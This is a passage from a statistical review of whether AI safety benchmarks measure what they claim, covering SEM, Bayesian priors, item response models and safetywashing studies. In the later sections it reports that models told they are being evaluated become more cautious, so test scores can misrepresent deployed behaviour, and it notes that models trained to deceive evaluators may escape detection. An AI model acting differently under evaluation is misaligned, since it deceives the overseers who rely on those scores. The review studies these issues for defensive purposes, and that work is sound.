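| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.123 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.096 | 0.77 |

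The last structure fits the correlations best, but Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor because it is simpler and predicts held-out answers better. Five of the six structures meet the usual cutoff for RMSEA, but none meets the cutoffs for CFI or SRMR. They say the cutoffs come from studies with 200 to 500 cases and fewer than 30 variables, and they base their choice on other checks. This approach is reasonable, but it ranks the six structures without showing that the best of them is good.

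Predictive accuracy doesn't show which structure is right either. The structure with unrelated factors fits the correlations worst but predicts as well as the bifactor structure, probably because an AI model's other answers on the same benchmark already provide most of the information needed. Hardy and colleagues attribute the low AUC of the two structures with correlated factors to overfitting, but fifteen extra correlations should cause little overfitting with thousands of cases. A problem in how the program calculated the factor scores seems at least as likely.

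The most informative check was to shuffle the benchmark labels across items. This lowered the CFI of the bifactor model from 0.843 to 0.797 and raised its RMSEA from 0.049 to 0.058. A bifactor model with meaningless specific factors therefore still passes the RMSEA cutoff, and fits about as well as correlated factors with the correct labels. The benchmark labels carry some information, but most of the fit comes from the general factor and the flexibility of the model.

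The comparison mainly rules out two explanations, that the benchmarks test unrelated abilities and that one general factor is enough to explain the answers. Even the best structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related, so something else the items share is affecting the scores.

It can't show that the general factor is a real ability. In a further analysis, the general factor rose steeply with the number of parameters, so it may largely reflect size, as Kearns suspected of a similar factor. Hardy and colleagues write that selecting a model "is not ontology". They add that bifactor models of human data are known to exaggerate general factors, and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models. The comparison of structures also treats thousands of related submissions as independent cases, which makes its significance tests too likely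 to give significant results, although later parts of the study correct for who submitted each model.

In the further analysis, the results most relevant to alignment are those for following instructions. The specific factor for the instruction-following benchmark hardly changed with model size, but it was much higher in models that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations. The same models scored lower on the specific factor for one of the reasoning benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to follow instructions may weaken some other ability, but they warn against reading any of their estimates as causal.

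The structure also affects which models rank highest. When they ranked the models by the general factor, adjusted for size, tuning and contributor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of the group stayed in the top 10%. A regulator could use such a leaderboard to find a group of strong models, but should not give much weight to first place.

### Adding prior information

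Bayesian SEM replaces the search for one best set of values with a probability distribution over all possible ones. The researcher states a prior distribution for each parameter, which describes the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. The program combines the two:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The likelihood is the probability of the data given the parameter values, which maximum likelihood estimation also maximizes. The posterior describes which parameter values are plausible after seeing the data, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Since the posterior can rarely be calculated exactly, the program draws thousands of values from it by simulation. It runs several simulations and compares them using the R-hat statistic, which is close to 1 when they agree.

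A researcher validating a refusal metric might centre the prior for its loadings on 0.6 because earlier refusal tests had similar loadings. The correlation between refusal and honesty could have a flat prior from −1 to 1. A prior that allows only positive error variances also rules out Heywood cases.

Priors are especially useful for cross-loadings. An ordinary factor model fixes every cross-loading at exactly zero, which is rarely true, but freeing all of them at once leaves too many unknowns for the data to determine. As a compromise, Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed in 2012 to give each cross-loading a normal prior with mean 0 and a small variance, such as 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so the prior gives a 95% probability that the cross-loading lies between about −0.2 and 0.2. The model can then estimate small nonzero cross-loadings, and can still estimate a large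 one if the data support it strongly enough.

### A prior that hides a contaminated test

How strongly the data must support it depends on the prior. Suppose a study of about 100 AI models estimates the cross-loading of R1 on capability at 0.30, which happens to be the true value, with a standard error of 0.15. If the likelihood and the prior are both normal, the posterior mean is an average of the estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). The estimate has a precision of 1 / 0.15² = 44.4, and the near-zero prior has a precision of 1 / 0.1² = 100. The posterior mean is therefore

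(44.4 × 0.30 + 100 × 0) / 144.4 = 0.09

and the posterior standard deviation is 1 / √144.4 = 0.083.

| Prior for the cross-loading | AI models | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 100 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 100 | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.26 |
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

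With the same data, a researcher using the flat prior would conclude that R1 is contaminated, while one using the near-zero prior would find no clear evidence of contamination and keep the test. Someone who had read the prompts in R1 and noticed that a model must decode them before it can refuse might use the third prior, and would be more certain of the contamination than the data alone allow. With 1,000 models, the near-zero prior no longer changes the conclusion.

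A researcher could honestly choose any of these priors, but a developer who wants a clean refusal test has an interest in choosing the second. Researchers should therefore justify their priors and show the results under reasonable alternatives. It also helps to set the priors before seeing the scores.

### Checking the fit and allowing for families

Bayesian SEM has its own test of fit, the posterior predictive check. The program draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate a dataset the same size as the real one, and measures how far each dataset lies from the correlations those values imply. Over many repetitions, it records how often the simulated data fit worse than the real data. If the model describes the data well, this should happen about half the time. A proportion close to zero means the real data contain a pattern the model can't produce.

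The check tends to be lenient because it uses the same data that shaped the posterior. Near-zero priors make it more lenient, since dozens of small cross-loadings can absorb misfit that an ordinary factor model would expose. Researchers should therefore examine the cross-loadings as well as the overall result. A good result also can't rule out equivalent models.

A Bayesian model can also account for related AI models by dividing each model's position on a factor into two parts:

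Fᵢ = u + dᵢ

where u is shared by the whole family and dᵢ belongs to the individual model. Both have a mean of zero, with variances τ² and σ². If the factor has variance 1 and models of the same family correlate at 0.6 on it, τ² is 0.6 and σ² is 0.4. The analysis then treats a fine-tuned copy as partly repeating the evidence from its relatives. Maximum likelihood can fit this term too, but with few families it often sets τ² to zero, as if the models were unrelated. A prior can prevent that, although with 17 families it would also have a good deal of influence on the answer.

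Hardy and colleagues included a similar term for contributors when they related the factors to model size. In a separate analysis of the leaderboard scores, they attributed 8.6% of the variance to the contributor and 4.2% to the architecture. Grouping models only by architecture would therefore miss similarities among models from the same contributor.

### Evidence from small samples

Researchers often choose Bayesian SEM because they have few cases. *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts* (Smid, McNeish and colleagues, 2020) reviews the simulation studies on this question and advises against doing so naively. With the software's diffuse default priors, the estimates could be severely biased, often more so than those from maximum likelihood and similar methods, and only real prior information reduced the bias.

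Vague default priors can distort estimates when the sample is small. Smid and Winter note that in the program Mplus, the default prior for a loading has a standard deviation of 100,000. If the factor and the test are both standardized, a loading normally lies between −1 and 1, yet this prior puts less than one part in 100,000 of its probability there. A large sample overwhelms the prior, but a small one may not, and the estimates of variances suffer most. Other programs have quite different defaults, so the choice of software can unintentionally change a study's conclusion.

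Smid and Winter list several warning signs, including simulations that jump to implausible values and a posterior that is much wider or narrower than expected from the data and the prior. A researcher can also rule out impossible values before starting. If a questionnaire outcome is scored from 0 to 20, for example, the prior need not allow an average of 5,000.

Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021), in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples*, object that the review gives too much weight to bias. They argue that in a small sample, how much an estimate varies from one sample to the next matters more. For example, an estimate that is 0.05 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, has a typical error of √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11, compared with 0.20 for an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.20. They present a Bayesian approach that is somewhat biased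 but has a smaller typical error than maximum likelihood.

Both sides can be right, because they are describing different priors. A sensible prior makes estimates more stable but adds a little bias, while a careless default can add bias without making them more stable. For a single study, Zitzmann and colleagues' criterion is probably better. But if every developer uses a prior that pulls cross-loadings towards zero, the errors will all be in the same direction, and averaging over many studies won't remove them.

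A recent comparison on real data gives the Bayesian method qualified support. Weiss, Elmdust and Goecke (2025), in *Small Samples, Big Insights*, fitted a bifactor model of creative thinking to answers from 198 people, then removed people 25 at a time. The usual fit indices deteriorated below 100 people, while the Bayesian simulations still agreed with one another at 50. The standard errors of some loadings also grew 40–50% faster with the conventional method. However, this agreement shows only that the program found the posterior, not that the posterior is close to the truth. The true values are unknown, so the study can't show which method's estimates were more accurate.

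With very few cases and vague priors, the main benefit of Bayesian estimation may be more cautious conclusions. *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads* (2025) compared it with maximum likelihood in multilevel models of repeated measurements on pairs of people. With only five pairs, maximum likelihood gave an effect of −0.76 with a standard error of 0.49, while zero was well inside the Bayesian interval. These results differ little, because an estimate 1.6 standard errors from zero wouldn't pass an ordinary significance test either. With 30 to 50 pairs, the two approaches agreed.

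### Choosing between the three methods

Recent comparisons have mostly covered two of the three methods at a time. Cheah and colleagues compared ordinary and consistent PLS, sum scores and maximum likelihood on one simulated survey, but included no Bayesian estimates. Weiss and colleagues left out PLS-SEM. Their results can't simply be combined, because the models, samples and priors differ. A fair three-way test would apply all the methods to the same simulated AI models, whose contamination and model families are known, and include both default and informative priors.

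Until someone runs such a test, researchers have to choose a method based on its assumptions. For a claim that several benchmarks measure one refusal tendency, covariance-based SEM is the natural starting point if there are several hundred reasonably independent AI models. With fewer, Bayesian SEM is more likely to give usable estimates, provided that the researcher can defend the priors. PLS-SEM is hard to justify for this claim at any sample size, because it doesn't model measurement error in the benchmarks. Dijkstra and Henseler's correction accounts for this error, but it relies on the same factor model as covariance-based SEM and also needs a large sample.

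| | PLS-SEM | Covariance-based SEM | Bayesian SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Weighted sums can stand in for the constructs | Common factors cause the indicators, and error is separate | The same factor model, plus a prior for every parameter |
| Sample demand | Runs with few cases, but its weights then follow chance correlations | Often several hundred independent cases to detect a contaminated test | Runs with few cases, but the priors then supply much of the answer |
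| Test offered | Thresholds for loadings and reliability; newer software adds a bootstrap test of the composite model | Chi-square test of the restrictions, with CFI, RMSEA and SRMR | Posterior predictive check, and comparison of results under different priors |
| Typical failure | Loadings too high and correlations between constructs too low | No solution, negative error variances, or a distorted factor correlation that passes the cutoffs | Default priors that add bias, or confident priors that hide a flaw |

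## Simpler methods and what they show about safety benchmarks

Covariance-based SEM often needs several hundred independent AI models to detect a contaminated test, and studies of safety benchmarks rarely have that many. Most of these studies use simpler methods, each suited to a narrower question.

### Sum scores with a correction for error

A regression among sum scores shows how closely the scores are related. To estimate how closely the constructs are related, the researcher also has to correct for attenuation. For k tests that correlate at r on average, Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of their sum:

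α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(α₁ × α₂)

In the six-test example, each alpha is 3 × 0.36 / 1.72 = 0.628, so the correction recovers the true value of 0.30, as consistent PLS did. With several predictors, the researcher corrects every correlation before running the regression.

The correction assumes that random measurement error is the tests' only flaw. If R1 also measures general capability, the correlation between the refusal and knowledge sums is 0.287 and the alpha of the refusal tests rises to 0.66. The corrected correlation is then 0.44, further from the true value of 0.30 than the uncorrected 0.287.

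Dividing by the reliabilities also increases sampling error. With 53 AI models, an observed correlation of 0.188 has a standard error of about 0.13, which the correction raises to about 0.21. A 95% interval around the corrected value of 0.30 would run from about −0.1 to 0.7.

### The dispute over sum scores

McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up items amounts to using a statistical model. A sum gives every item the same weight, which in factor analysis corresponds to equal loadings and equal error variances. They fitted this restricted model to six ability tests taken by 301 people, and its scores correlated perfectly with the sums. When they let the loadings differ, the estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, and the sums shared only 76% of their variance with the new factor scores. Two people with the same total could therefore have quite different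 factor scores. They conclude that a sum needs the same justification as any other measurement model.

Their example is not ideal for the purpose, because three of the six tests measure reading and vocabulary and the other three measure speed, such as counting dots quickly. The low loadings probably reflect a second ability. If so, two separate sums would be a better remedy than unequal weights.

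Widaman and Revelle (2024) defend sum scores in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, part of a long exchange on the subject. Their main argument is that the items must share one dimension but need not have equal loadings. If the loadings differ, only the formula for reliability has to change. For three tests with loadings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the true reliability of the sum is 0.630, and alpha gives 0.625. The best possible weights would raise the true reliability to only 0.650, and a researcher would have to estimate those weights from a sample.

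For a safety metric, the argument for sums is stronger, because their definition doesn't change from study to study. But neither side defends adding up items that measure different things, so a developer has to check first whether the items measure the same thing.

### Agreement within and between named concepts

The most direct check of convergent and discriminant validity is a table of correlations between benchmarks, grouped by labels such as "refusal". The table requires no weights, loadings or path diagram.

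Desai and colleagues made such a table after labelling 17 capability benchmarks with four concepts and 39 safety benchmarks with seven. They left out four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results depended heavily on answer format. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole model families, to allow for related models.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content agreed much less, with correlations within each group often near zero or negative. Because a safety concept may have several dimensions or depend on the user and the setting, Desai and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the benchmarks are poorly constructed. Weak agreement still matters to anyone who reads only one score, because another benchmark with the same label could rank the models differently.

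For each pair of benchmarks, they also predicted held-out answers to individual items twice, once from a single trait shared by both benchmarks and once from a separate trait for each. The table shows how much the separate traits improved the AUC of the predictions.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
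| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning and knowledge look like one ability. The last row is harder to interpret, because the large improvement may come from a single tendency that the two kinds of benchmark score in opposite directions. Over-refusal benchmarks reward a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses almost everything does well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal ones. The shared-trait model can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other.

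A correlation table can also reveal a mislabelled benchmark. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

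### Separating the prompts from the judge

Two benchmarks with the same label usually differ in both their prompts and their scoring, so a plain correlation can't show which difference causes a disagreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two effects by evaluating 13 open models on all 25 combinations of five prompt sets and five scoring procedures.

Changing the scoring procedure moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, but for only 8 of the 13 models. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 across scoring procedures and 0.099 across prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

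The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks under every combination, but the ranks of those in the middle changed a lot. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. A developer with a middling model could therefore improve its apparent rank by choosing a favourable scoring procedure.

They also checked whether rankings for the same type of harm on different benchmarks agreed more than rankings for different types of harm on the same benchmark. The table shows five of the ten types.

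| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten types passed, all by small margins. The high correlations for fraud and adult content may also be partly due to the choice of models. Three of the 13 models were "abliterated", meaning edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Including such extreme cases can make almost any two refusal scores agree. Even with these models included, the benchmarks did not agree much on privacy and political campaigning.

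### Principal components and random data

Principal component analysis uses the whole correlation table at once to find a pattern. In the six-test example, the first component accounts for 34% of the total variance, although the tests measure two constructs.

Even unrelated scores produce a first component, so a first component's share of the variance has to be compared with what random data would give. Parallel analysis does this by simulating many datasets of the same size with unrelated scores. It keeps a component only if it explains more variance than, say, 95% of the corresponding components in the simulated data.

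*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why the check matters. It examines benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Eighteen models released in 2024 and 2025 had scores on all three. The analysis also included two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

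The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance in these five scores and could easily be mistaken for a general safety factor. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the scores to remove any real relations, the first component still typically had an eigenvalue of 1.71, or 34% of the variance. To pass the parallel analysis, a component needed an eigenvalue of 2.18, or 44%. The observed component passed with the original scores, but its share fell to 40.8% with ranks, which are less sensitive to extreme values, so the rank-based analysis retained no factor.

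The component's direction is another reason for doubt. AgentHarm pointed the opposite way from the other two safety scores and both knowledge tests, and its direction changed without Meta's models. Wang and colleagues make no claim about an underlying safety factor.

Correlations from a small sample can be misleading. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

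The three benchmarks ranked the models differently, but noise in the items is unlikely to explain this. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with a corrected reliability of at least 0.96.

### Item response models

Correlating total scores treats all items alike, even though some are much harder than others. An item response model takes this into account:

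P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's position on the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. If a is 2 and b is 0, a model at θ = 0 passes half the time and a model at θ = 1 passes 88% of the time.

Item response models need a lot of data to estimate each item well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted them to 5,067 items from eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 AI models. To test the estimates, they picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half of the AI models and re-estimated those items in the other half. On the AdvBench refusal benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. This is capitalization on chance, which also affects PLS weights in small samples. Adding prior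 distributions that discourage extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

For the 134 models with complete data, they then estimated a separate trait for each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the eight results.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

A single safety factor fits very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the usual limit of 0.06. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors, and the version based on principal components supported two. The researchers say they cannot settle the choice between two and three.

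Another reason to be cautious about the third factor is that it may reflect a shared scoring method. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58 and are the only two of the eight that score responses by matching strings of text. Desai and colleagues found this effect for benchmarks scored by language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings that still need validation.

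The first factor is more informative. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. An average of HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would cancel most of the differences between models. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate at −0.7, the standard deviation of their average is

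√[(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7) / 4] = 0.39

compared with 0.71 for two unrelated scores. Two models with opposite habits could receive nearly the same safety score.

Adding SORRY-Bench weights the average towards refusal. A model one standard deviation above the mean on HarmBench would be expected to score 0.89 standard deviations above it on SORRY-Bench and 0.7 below it on OR-Bench-Hard. Its standardized scores would then average (1 + 0.89 − 0.7) / 3 = 0.40. A developer could therefore raise the overall score by making a model refuse more of everything, because the suite contains more tests of refusal than of over-refusal.

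### HarmBench item by item

Stewart and colleagues asked whether even a single benchmark measures one attribute. Four HELM Safety datasets seem to measure refusal, but three were almost useless for this test because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. The remaining dataset was HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 items.

They compared item response models by how well the models predicted held-out answers. They measured this with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Converting log-loss back into a probability makes the results easier to read.

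| Model of the responses | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, standard version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: standard, contextual and copyright prompts | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions: one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row makes one dimension look worse than it is. A simpler one-dimensional model, which gives all items the same discrimination, had a log-loss of 0.330. The standard version probably did so badly because it was hard to estimate from 81 models. The comparison between 0.322 and 0.258 is fairer, and three dimensions still did better in all five random splits of the data.

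Much of the difference came from prompts that ask for copyrighted text. With those prompts excluded, separating direct requests from requests embedded in a longer scenario lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, raising the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. A regulator might reasonably combine direct and embedded requests, but has much less reason to combine either with the copyright prompts.

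Combining the three kinds of prompt can also create apparent differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and found 13 items on which the matched models still differed. When they matched the models separately within each kind of prompt, only one item still differed. They warn that this doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, partly because the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

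### Capability after the safetywashing debate

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as general capability did. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The later studies support the warning for some benchmarks, but also show that the relation between safety scores and capability varies with the concept measured, the scoring rule and the set of models.

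Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions, so capability can't explain all safety scores in the same way.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the concept. Wang and colleagues calculated several scores from the same R-Judge answers. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal credit for recognizing safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16. The official score, F1, correlated at 0.76. F1 has another defect, because it gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

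F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% unsafe records, this is 0.690, which beat five of the 21 AI models tested. No correlation was needed to find this problem.

The estimated correlation also depends on which models are included. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but there was not enough data to establish whether the relation had really changed. An average across all safety benchmarks would have hidden these differences. Controlling for capability also requires a good measure of it, and MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not skill in using tools.

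### What a PLS-SEM checklist would have passed

None of these studies used PLS-SEM, but their published figures are enough to estimate its usual statistics. The estimates in the table assume equal weights, roughly equal loadings and reversed OR-Bench-Hard scores. For HarmBench, they use the estimated correlations between the three factors (0.785, 0.603 and 0.451), so figures computed from actual scores would be somewhat lower.

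| Construct a user might define | Evidence of a problem | AVE | Composite reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety", from eight benchmarks | One factor has an RMSEA of 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| "Harmful refusal", from HarmBench's three kinds of prompt | Three dimensions predict answers better than one | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| "Contextual harm", from AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Both score responses by matching text | 0.79 | 0.88 |

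All three constructs would pass the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70. In the first row, the true AVE is about 0.47, and the inflation in PLS-SEM would be just enough to raise it above 0.50. If the loadings varied more, the AVE might fall below 0.50, but a user could then drop the weakest benchmarks and rerun the model.

Inflation isn't the main problem in the other two rows. HarmBench would still pass with a corrected AVE of 0.61, because different attributes can be related strongly enough to pass. A factor model of the three HarmBench scores couldn't reject a single factor either, since three correlations leave no testable restrictions. Stewart and colleagues found the problem because they analyzed the individual items.

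PLS-SEM would have revealed some problems. If the user forgot to reverse OR-Bench-Hard, its negative loading would be a clear warning. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio could also show that two separately defined constructs overlap. But the usual checklist doesn't cover whether benchmarks share a judge, whether a program that always answers "unsafe" would score well, or whether the rankings would hold under a different scoring procedure.

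### Changing the trait

The most direct test of Borsboom's causal condition is to change the attribute and see whether the score changes with it.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, did this for SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models when no suitable safety benchmark is available. One language model plays the user, a second is tested, and a third judges the conversation. They used eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and law. They tested ordinary models of three sizes and abliterated versions of the same models, which are similarly capable but much less likely to refuse.

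The scores separated the ordinary model from the abliterated one well. With the more reliable judges, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every model size. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. The model being tested also had the largest influence on the score, with a partial η² of 0.52 (the share of variance a factor explains once the others are accounted for). The simulated user and the judge had smaller but still substantial effects, with values of 0.28 and 0.25.

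This is better evidence than a high loading, because the experiment changed refusal while keeping the size and type of model the same. It is still limited because all the tested models came from the Qwen3.5 family, and because removing the tendency to refuse is a drastic change. A score could detect that change and still be too crude to rank two ordinary models. Similarly, two of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's three abliterated models stayed near the unsafe end under every combination, while the middle ranks kept changing. Gautam and colleagues say that their test does not establish construct validity, and that whoever deploys the model still has to show that the score reflects safety in that setting.

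A second experiment could change something that the score is not supposed to measure. The contaminated version of R1 has an extra loading of 0.3 on capability. If a researcher reduced only refusal by one standard deviation, all three refusal tests should fall by 0.6. If the researcher instead raised only capability by the same amount, R1 should rise by 0.3 while R2 and R3 stayed the same. The second result would expose the contamination without a factor model or hundreds of AI models. It is hard to change one attribute of a language model without affecting others, so the researcher would also have to check what else the training changed.

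The same approach works for automated judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests seven judges in four domains by changing texts in ways that should alter the verdict. Human annotators decide which changes qualify, so that the test doesn't rely on one language model to check another. A control condition tests whether irrelevant changes also alter the verdict. A judge needs to do well on both tests, because one that changed its verdict after every edit would pass the first without distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

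Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed a different weakness by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, the median refusal estimate rose by 1.69 units of θ. For an item of average discrimination (a = 1), this would raise a model's pass rate from 50% to 84%. The score correctly registered a change in behaviour, but the change was specific to the test, so a benchmark can measure refusal accurately during an evaluation and still give a false picture of how the model behaves for ordinary users.

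Some of this behaviour is detectable. A check for improbable patterns of passes and failures flagged 80–100% of runs in which the instruction applied only to certain items, with a false-positive rate of 10%. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like a naturally strict one. Comparing the result with the model's earlier scores caught most of the rest. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to deceive evaluators might be harder to catch.

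### Predicting behaviour outside the benchmark

Even a score that responds correctly to experiments may not predict what happens elsewhere. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality passed a test of convergent validity because, across 17 language models, they correlated with one another as theories about people predict. But they failed to predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, some of the correlations with behaviour, such as recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, were negative, so a developer who relied on the questionnaires could have chosen the more biased model.

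Wang and colleagues found a more encouraging result for AgentHarm. Models that carried out fewer harmful tasks also complied less often with harmful requests in a separate jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after controlling for knowledge, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when resampling by developer. Wang and colleagues count this as convergent evidence because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which could make a willing but incompetent model look safer than it is.

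How people deploy a model can also change its safety results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares direct use of a model with use through scaffolds, which are programs that divide a task into steps and pass them to the model. One simple scaffold processes pieces of the input separately and then combines the results. Across four safety benchmarks, it raised the rate of unsafe results by roughly 7 percentage points, an increase that a developer who tests only the bare model would miss.

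All of these outcomes come from other tests, and none of the studies compares benchmark scores with harmful incidents after release. To make that comparison, a developer would have to record the scores before release, then count incidents relative to how often people make risky requests. Each released model would provide only one case. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
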